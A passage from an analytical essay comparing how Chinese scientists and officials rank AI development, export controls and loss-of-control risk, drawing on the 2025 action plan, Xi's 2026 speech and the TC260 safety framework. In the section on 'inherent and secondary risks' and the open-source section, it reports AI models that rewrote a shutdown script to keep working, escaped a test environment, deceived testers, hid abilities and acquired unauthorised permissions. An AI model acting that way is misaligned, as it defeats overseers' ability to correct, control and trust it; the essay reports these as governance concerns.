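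Her article a few days later, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), repeats the complaint almost word for word. Both versions are written accounts, so they may be sharper than what she said in person. But she was evidently happy for foreigners to know her view of American restrictions. That July she signed the Shanghai statement, whose published summaries contain no such complaint.

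### When the meeting is about trade

Chinese and American experts can agree on a text about export controls when export controls are on the agenda. Former officials and experts from both countries met in Beijing in October 2025. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) records that both sides thought tariffs and export controls had harmed each other's economies. They recommended replacing broad chip restrictions with permits for uses that do not affect national security, and creating a process for removing companies from control lists. They also wanted to avoid "over-securitization", which is close to Xi's complaint about overstretching national security.

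The participants also recommended a high-level dialogue between AI labs and safety experts on loss of control. They did not discuss capacity-building for developing countries. Xue did almost the reverse in Washington, though Xue and the participants both dealt with Americans. A document with foreign signatories can therefore still discuss chips, but scientists from many countries have less reason to raise the subject at a meeting about safety.

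By contrast, speakers at events with a Chinese host do not always talk about development. When Peking University launched a project on AI guardrails with foreign scholars in January 2026, the remarks reported in *Global research project on AI guardrails launched in Beijing* (Zhang, 2026) were about disaster, fragmented governance and the need for consensus.

### Officials at the summits

The first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, is a good test of whether officials change their message, because the British hosts wanted to discuss extreme risks. Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, told the opening session that countries of any size have "equal rights to develop and use AI". He also called for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms, according to Coulter, Sandle and James of Reuters. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit*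 reports that the Chinese delegation asked for more representation for developing countries and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative.

Wu did adapt to the occasion. He called for testing and assessment, and RTHK headlined its report *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Neither Reuters nor Xinhua reports a complaint about export controls, although the United States had tightened its chip rules two weeks earlier and the Initiative objects to such measures. Short news reports could have left a complaint out. If Wu made none, he kept the claim to an equal right but omitted the objection to export controls, which partly supports the audience explanation.

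The Chinese government has otherwise tended to give different audiences the same document. Its 2025 submission to the UN commission on science and technology was the Initiative again, although that body was much more interested in poorer countries than the Bletchley hosts were.

The later summits, in Paris and India, are weaker evidence of whether Chinese speakers adapt to their audience, because China's message already suited them. Yao and colleagues note that the hosts had shifted the focus from safety to development, innovation and investment. China signed the Paris summit's closing statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and Chen Jiachang had little need to change his message when he promoted the UN resolution in India.

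Officials have been more direct with the United States itself. At the 2024 Geneva talks, for example, they objected to American restrictions. This is easier to explain if they raise export controls with the government that can lift them than if they avoid offending Western counterparts.

Listeners also choose what to repeat. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by MIRI, an American research institute that warns of human extinction from AI, opens its list of Chinese statements with Xi's July 2026 call to "forestall loss of control". Cambodia's prime minister, at the conference where Xi spoke, was more interested in practical help. Western safety researchers and Southeast Asian leaders could therefore come away from the same speech with different ideas of China's message.

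### What the comparison cannot separate

The table brings the cases together. "Yes" means that the speaker or text raised the subject, not that it was the main point.

| Speaker or text | Foreign involvement | Help for poorer countries | Export controls or blocs | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists: IDAIS statements, 2023–2026 | Co-signatories | Little | No | Yes |
| Experts: digital economy dialogue, 2025 | Co-signatories | No | Yes | Yes |
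| Fu Ying in Paris, 2025 | Audience | Briefly | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan in Washington, 2026 | Audience | Yes | No | Yes |
| Experts: World Internet Conference report, 2025 | Co-leader and contributors | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scientists: initiative of 16 societies, 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Experts: Fudan report on governance, 2026 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Officials at Bletchley, 2023 | Counterparts | Yes | None reported | Yes (human control) |
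| Officials: Global AI Governance Initiative, 2023 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes (human control) |

The rows without foreign involvement cover every theme, and every "no" is in a row with foreign involvement, which gives some support to the audience explanation. But the rows also differ in authorship, sponsorship and scope. The April initiative was a general programme issued by societies and sponsored by an association close to the party-state. The London statement dealt with a few specific dangers, and was signed by named individuals and sponsored by an American non-profit. General programmes have room for every theme, which alone could explain most of the rows that cover them all.

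Isolating the effect of the audience would require texts by the same people, on the same subject and for the same sponsor, written with and without foreign partners. None of these pairs meets all those conditions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led both of their joint texts, which suggest that purpose matters a great deal. Fu's message hardly changed between her remarks and her article.

### What Chinese scientists can sign

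Political constraint affects texts written for Chinese sponsors as well as those written with foreigners. A researcher writing for a state-backed body has reason to endorse equal rights and oppose blocs, whether or not these themes matter much to that researcher. The April initiative ends with a "community with a shared future for mankind", one of Xi's best-known phrases, which hardly anyone in a Chinese scientific society would propose deleting. Texts for Chinese sponsors may therefore overstate scientists' interest in the official themes, just as the IDAIS statements may understate it.

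These texts show constraint most clearly in whom they criticise. Zeng and colleagues condemn other countries' export controls and hold up China's rules on labelling AI-generated content as an example. They do not mention China's own controls on rare earths, which by then had disrupted foreign manufacturers. An independent author who opposed export controls in principle would probably have mentioned China's as well.

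A text with American co-signatories went a little further. According to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the Chinese side at the digital economy dialogue acknowledged that China's retaliatory rare-earth measures could reduce its market share. This criticism is mild and commercial, and most participants were not AI safety researchers. But a scientist who wanted to criticise both governments' controls might find it easier in a joint text, where the criticism of China could come from the foreign side.

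## Do the state and the scientists have different priorities?

Chinese officials and the scientists who sign the IDAIS statements seem to rank their aims differently, but they are closer than their texts suggest. Both groups want AI to develop and want people to stay in control of it. The Chinese government puts far more effort into development, and it has adopted many of the scientists' concerns but not the limits they propose. There is no sign that it has publicly rejected any of their main proposals.

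### Three kinds of difference

A "difference in priorities" could mean that the state and the scientists write about different subjects, rank the same aims differently, or support incompatible policies.

Suppose the health ministry in the earlier example can afford either a data centre or a team to test AI models. If two officials write memos, one about each option, but agree on which to fund first, they differ only in subject. If they disagree on which to fund first, they have different priorities. If one wants to install a model that the other wants to ban, their policies are incompatible.

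The two groups' statements and speeches differ mostly in the subjects they cover, and even those overlap. The Oxford signatories asked governments in 2023 to "rein in reckless competition", according to CHAI. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos against "reckless competition among countries", in a speech that MIRI quotes. How each group uses scarce resources, such as money, deadlines and a leader's speaking time, is better evidence of how it ranks its priorities. Finding incompatible policies requires looking at how officials respond to particular proposals.

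### The 2025 action plan, point by point

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has 13 points. The table uses the English text from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

| Point | Main subject | What it contains on risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities of AI | Nothing |
| 2 | Innovation | Nothing |
| 3 | Use across industries | Nothing |
| 4 | Infrastructure, including for the Global South | Nothing |
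| 5 | Open-source AI | Safety guidelines for open-source communities |
| 6 | Data | Privacy, data security and bias |
| 7 | Energy and environment | Environmental harm only |
| 8 | Technical standards | Security standards; balancing progress with risk prevention |
| 9 | Use in public services | Regular safety assessments |
| 10 | AI safety | The whole point |
| 11 | The UN's Global Digital Compact | A passing reference to "safe" development |
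| 12 | Capacity-building | Mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Dialogue between companies, researchers and governments | A passing reference to safety cooperation |

Eight of the plan's 13 points are mainly about building, spreading or using AI (1 to 6, 9 and 12). Only point 10 is wholly about safety, though it is the longest and has about an eighth of the words in the 13 points. In it, the government asks for risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems, testing, emergency response, traceable AI services, and research to make AI easier to interpret. The newsletter aisafetychina called the plan's safety proposals detailed but found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

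Most of point 10 could appear in an IDAIS statement. But point 10 sets no limit on what anyone may build, and the plan never mentions loss of control. The preamble comes closest, listing controllability among its principles and referring to "unprecedented risks and challenges". The Chinese government first used that phrase about AI earlier the same year, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20*.

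### Xi's speech, part by part

A year later, risk was more prominent. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) made four observations, on innovation, risk, respect for different civilisations, and global governance. Without the greetings and thanks, the English text has 15 paragraphs. By my count, six are mainly about development, access to AI or what China offers other countries, and three are mainly about risk. Four mix the two or concern governance in general. The remaining two are a welcome and the passage on civilisations.

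Xi also opened with four questions for the world. Only one, about the widening divide between countries, concerned access. The other three were about how to get along with thinking machines, how to ensure security when algorithms take part in decisions, and how to handle ethical problems.

His promises were less balanced. Everything he newly offered, from training places to weather warnings, was for developing countries. He offered nothing comparable on safety, such as money for research or a date for a new law. Promises take money and work to keep, so they are better evidence than paragraphs of how he ranks the two aims. But he was addressing many leaders who wanted help with AI, and a donor would naturally announce aid at such a meeting.

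### "Inherent and secondary risks"

In his observation on risk, Xi asked countries to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI. He mentioned loss of control near the end, where he asked them to "constantly refine measures" to prevent it.

The first phrase comes from Chinese regulators, who define it in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), the third edition of guidance from a national standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration. Inherent risks are flaws in the technology itself, including its data and computing equipment. A separate category covers misuse and other dangers in how AI is applied. Secondary risks are AI's wider effects on society, the environment, culture and ethics, and might include AI escaping human control. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* gives more ordinary examples,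 such as lost jobs and students who rely on AI so much that they don't think creatively. "Secondary" therefore means that a risk follows from the spread of AI, not that it matters less.

Rebecca Arcesati told DigiChina that the distinction could be a sign that Xi is worried about design flaws in models and about systems that behave unpredictably. She was cautious because an essay published the day before in the Communist Party's main theory journal had interpreted human control to include preserving people's judgement and power. Western debates focus more on superintelligence.

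The framework came out two months after the speech and supports her suggestion. TC260 lists among the inherent risks models that acquire permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive the people testing them, hide their real abilities or refuse instructions. It also cites reports of models that rewrote a shutdown script to keep working, or broke out of a test environment and into real systems. These are standard concerns of alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The framework clearly follows Xi, since it refers to his four questions and repeats his list of safeguards almost word for word. It shows how Chinese regulators understood him, though it does not prove what he had in mind.

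Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group was more struck by where the passage came in the speech. Chinese leaders used to leave safety to the end of their remarks, or mention it briefly with other topics. She sees a "subtle but meaningful posture shift" and attributes it to the progress of Chinese models. When those models lagged, officials thought the safety of the underlying models was a distant problem. Now that Chinese models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to show that it shares other countries' concerns. Lu leaves open whether the shift is strategic or opportunistic. The motive may not matter much in practice, because the government would still be testing dangerous models even if it did so only to reassure foreign customers.

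### Safety rules at home

Chinese regulators wrote about loss of control well before Xi did. In the September 2024 first edition of the framework, they said that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Six months earlier, the scientists in Beijing had proposed red lines against self-replication and power-seeking. The regulators described much the same dangers as risks to manage rather than things to forbid.

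The rules have since become more specific. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, telling developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour and saying that users should keep final authority over an agent's decisions. In November the state planning commission said it planned safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), a summary of press reports that gives no timetable.

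Much of this work concerns everyday failures. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led test for problems such as data leaks and invented facts. Lu says China still imposes only modest requirements on the models themselves and concentrates on how people apply them. By contrast, the scientists at Oxford and Beijing wanted developers of the most advanced models to prove that their systems would not cross red lines.

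The framework contains the clearest official ranking. It asks for equal emphasis on development and security but calls innovation and development the "first task" (*diyi yaowu*), even though it is a document about safety. The same sentence makes preventing risks the "starting point and end point" of the work, so the order is debatable. The framework also counts foreign export controls as a safety risk, because they could cut off China's supply of chips and software. Officials can therefore give safety a high priority and mean something quite different by it than the scientists do.

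Part of the disagreement may be about facts rather than values. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major think tank with ties to the state accepted that highly general AI might escape control, but ranked this a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes Chinese policymakers as largely seeing AI as powerful but governable. People who think loss of control is a distant risk will give it lower priority than people who expect it soon, even if both want to prevent it.

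Such estimates can change quickly. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, warned that an "intelligence explosion" could threaten human survival. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), the analyst Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article did not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view. Chan (2026) notes in *How China became climate-pilled* that Chinese leaders began to take climate change seriously only in the late 2000s. He thinks AI safety also has to become a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand.

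### A third of the research budget

At Oxford, the scientists showed how highly they rank safety by asking leading AI developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on it, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion. The Beijing signatories repeated the request, as the copy of their statement in AGORA shows.

The Chinese government does not publish a figure for safety research, so it is impossible to say exactly how far China is from this target. The American Science and Technology Policy Institute warned that estimates of the government's total AI spending are also uncertain. It identified four channels for the money: a science foundation, key research programmes, megaprojects and state investment funds.

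The available evidence points to a large imbalance between state support for AI development and for safety research. The security company Recorded Future estimated in early 2025 that government-led funding for AI was probably higher in China than in the United States. According to Lawfare, Chinese cities compete to subsidise AI developers, and Beijing offers them vouchers for computing power. The University of Marburg's *China's AI Priorities Reflected in Latest Science Funding Call* (2026) describes a call from the national science foundation for projects that use AI in fields such as fusion energy. Sixth Tone reported in about early 2024 that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, though a new grant programme had just been announced.

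Safety research has grown since then. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports that Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on the safety of advanced AI in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Paper counts don't measure funding, and many researchers have general university funding. But if the state were spending close to a third of its AI research budget on safety, there would probably be large programmes to cite.

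No other government is known to meet the target either, so missing it does not set China apart from the United States. The target would leave up to two thirds of the money for making AI more capable or more useful, so the scientists who demand it are not against development.

### Market access

Beijing has ignored the proposal to make access to world markets depend on safety rules. It appears in neither the 2025 action plan nor Xi's speech, and no official is known to have criticised it.

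Point 12 of the action plan makes a loosely related proposal for "mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under such a scheme, a Brazilian regulator might accept a Chinese laboratory's test results. This would reward companies that pass a test, since they would not have to repeat it in every country. The scientists also wanted a penalty for countries whose rules fall short. A government could support both, but China has so far proposed only the reward.

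### Limits on dangerous models

Beijing has adopted the scientists' concern about dangerous models and some of their language. The framework calls for work on shared guidelines for catastrophic AI risks. *Qiushi* and the regulators now describe dangers that mainly scientists used to discuss. But China has not proposed an international ban on building any class of model, whereas the Venice signatories proposed one for the longer term.

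Officials have rejected a similar-sounding plan that Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed in September 2026, a "worldwide pacing of the frontier" that would require China's cooperation. The foreign ministry replied on 14 September that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, as Lim reports. Regulators released the new safety framework the same day, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026).

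The two events can be reconciled. Alongside his warning, Amodei wanted democracies to keep as large a lead as possible and continue restricting chip sales, according to The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026). A Chinese official could reject those two aims and still accept much of the warning. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told reporters that Amodei and the Chinese government had more in common than people might assume. The scientists' proposals do not mention anyone's lead, so the ministry's reply was not a judgment on them.

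Still, Beijing is unlikely to accept a slower pace from anyone. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia calls AI a "core sovereignty capability" that China would not risk after years of catching up. When Xi visited Washington later that month, neither government agreed to slow anything down, according to SCSP's *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (2026). The scientists' and officials' policies are most likely to conflict if they ever have to choose between stopping a dangerous model and continuing to compete.

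Chinese companies would also have to choose. Zhipu, whose chief executive has signed an IDAIS statement, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". The Beijing red lines forbid AI systems from improving themselves without explicit human approval and assistance. Zhipu might well stay within them, but only if people still have a real role in the training.

### Open source

Beijing has partly adopted the scientists' concerns about open-source models. In 2025 regulators acknowledged that criminals could use such models to train malicious ones. They proposed stronger assessment of security flaws, a remedy the Carnegie Endowment (2025) found unsatisfying. The 2026 framework adds that users can remove an open model's safeguards and that developers cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because outsiders have trouble checking how their safeguards work.

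The government has not required developers to register powerful open models or delay their release, as the scientists proposed, but it may be moving that way. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* expects that officials may introduce stricter rules for riskier models. In the closed talks on foreign access to Chinese models, the options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable models inside China, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Keeping a model in China would limit its spread, but would also deny it to the developing countries that China has promised to help.

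Companies have also taken some steps. *AI Safety in China*, published by Concordia AI, recently carried headlines about a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and curbs on cyberattacks in Moonshot's Kimi. Moonshot had good reason to act, since its open model Kimi K3 got around the barriers of a British government test environment in August 2026.

China also has practical reasons to keep models open. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* notes that Chinese companies have too few chips to both serve many users and train new models. Users can run open models on their own computers. American chip controls may therefore make Beijing less willing to accept the scientists' limits on open release.

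### Could one agreement include both?

Both sets of aims are already on the same agenda at the United Nations. According to Brookings, the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July 2026 had sessions on closing the AI divide and on safe and trustworthy AI. An agenda is much easier to agree on than a treaty because it requires no concessions.

An AI treaty would need to offer countries something in return for accepting limits, and the usual model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970. Members that renounced nuclear weapons and accepted inspections got the right to peaceful nuclear energy and a promise of help with it. The countries with nuclear weapons promised to negotiate on disarmament.

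Most countries have kept their side of the treaty, but the help created problems. India, which never joined the treaty, tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten their rules on sales. Some developing countries regarded the group as a cartel that took back part of what the treaty had promised them. China joined the group in 2004, so it can evidently accept an exclusive group of exporters when it agrees about the danger and is a member.

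AI fits the nuclear model poorly in one respect. Inspectors can measure uranium, and the fuel for an ordinary power station is not enriched enough for a bomb. Copying an AI model leaves no material to measure, and the same model may help both a doctor and a terrorist. Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium because they are physical, scarce and hard to make.

AI computing power is also concentrated in very few countries. According to Brookings, the UN's scientific panel found that the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 percent. These two countries would therefore have to accept nearly all of the restraint at first. Cameroon could not ask for much in return for promising not to build a model that it cannot afford.

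### Sharing the benefits

Several researchers have proposed ways to share AI's benefits. In 2024 the American lawyer Cullen O'Keefe suggested "Chips for Peace", in which leading AI countries would regulate their own developers, share the benefits of safe AI with others, and stop non-members from undercutting the rules. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI in Britain, compares three things countries could share: resources such as computing power, access to finished AI systems, and money.

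Computing power, access to a finished AI system and money each have drawbacks as forms of help. Computing power gives a country the most independence, but the country could also use the chips to train something dangerous. Access to a finished system is safer because the supplier can watch for misuse and cut off users, but this also leaves users dependent on the supplier. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models for 18 days. Money avoids both problems, but rich countries have often delivered less aid than they promised, and the recipient may still find no one willing to sell it chips.

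Chinese officials would also object to O'Keefe's version because he imagined the United States and its allies in the lead, with export controls as one way to deal with non-members. That is very close to the exclusive group that the Global AI Governance Initiative opposes. Chinese officials would be more likely to consider a scheme that China helped to design, with the same safety tests for American and Chinese models. Many of the scientists could probably support that too, since the Beijing signatories had already asked for broad access to AI's benefits in the same sentence as limits on the most dangerous technologies.
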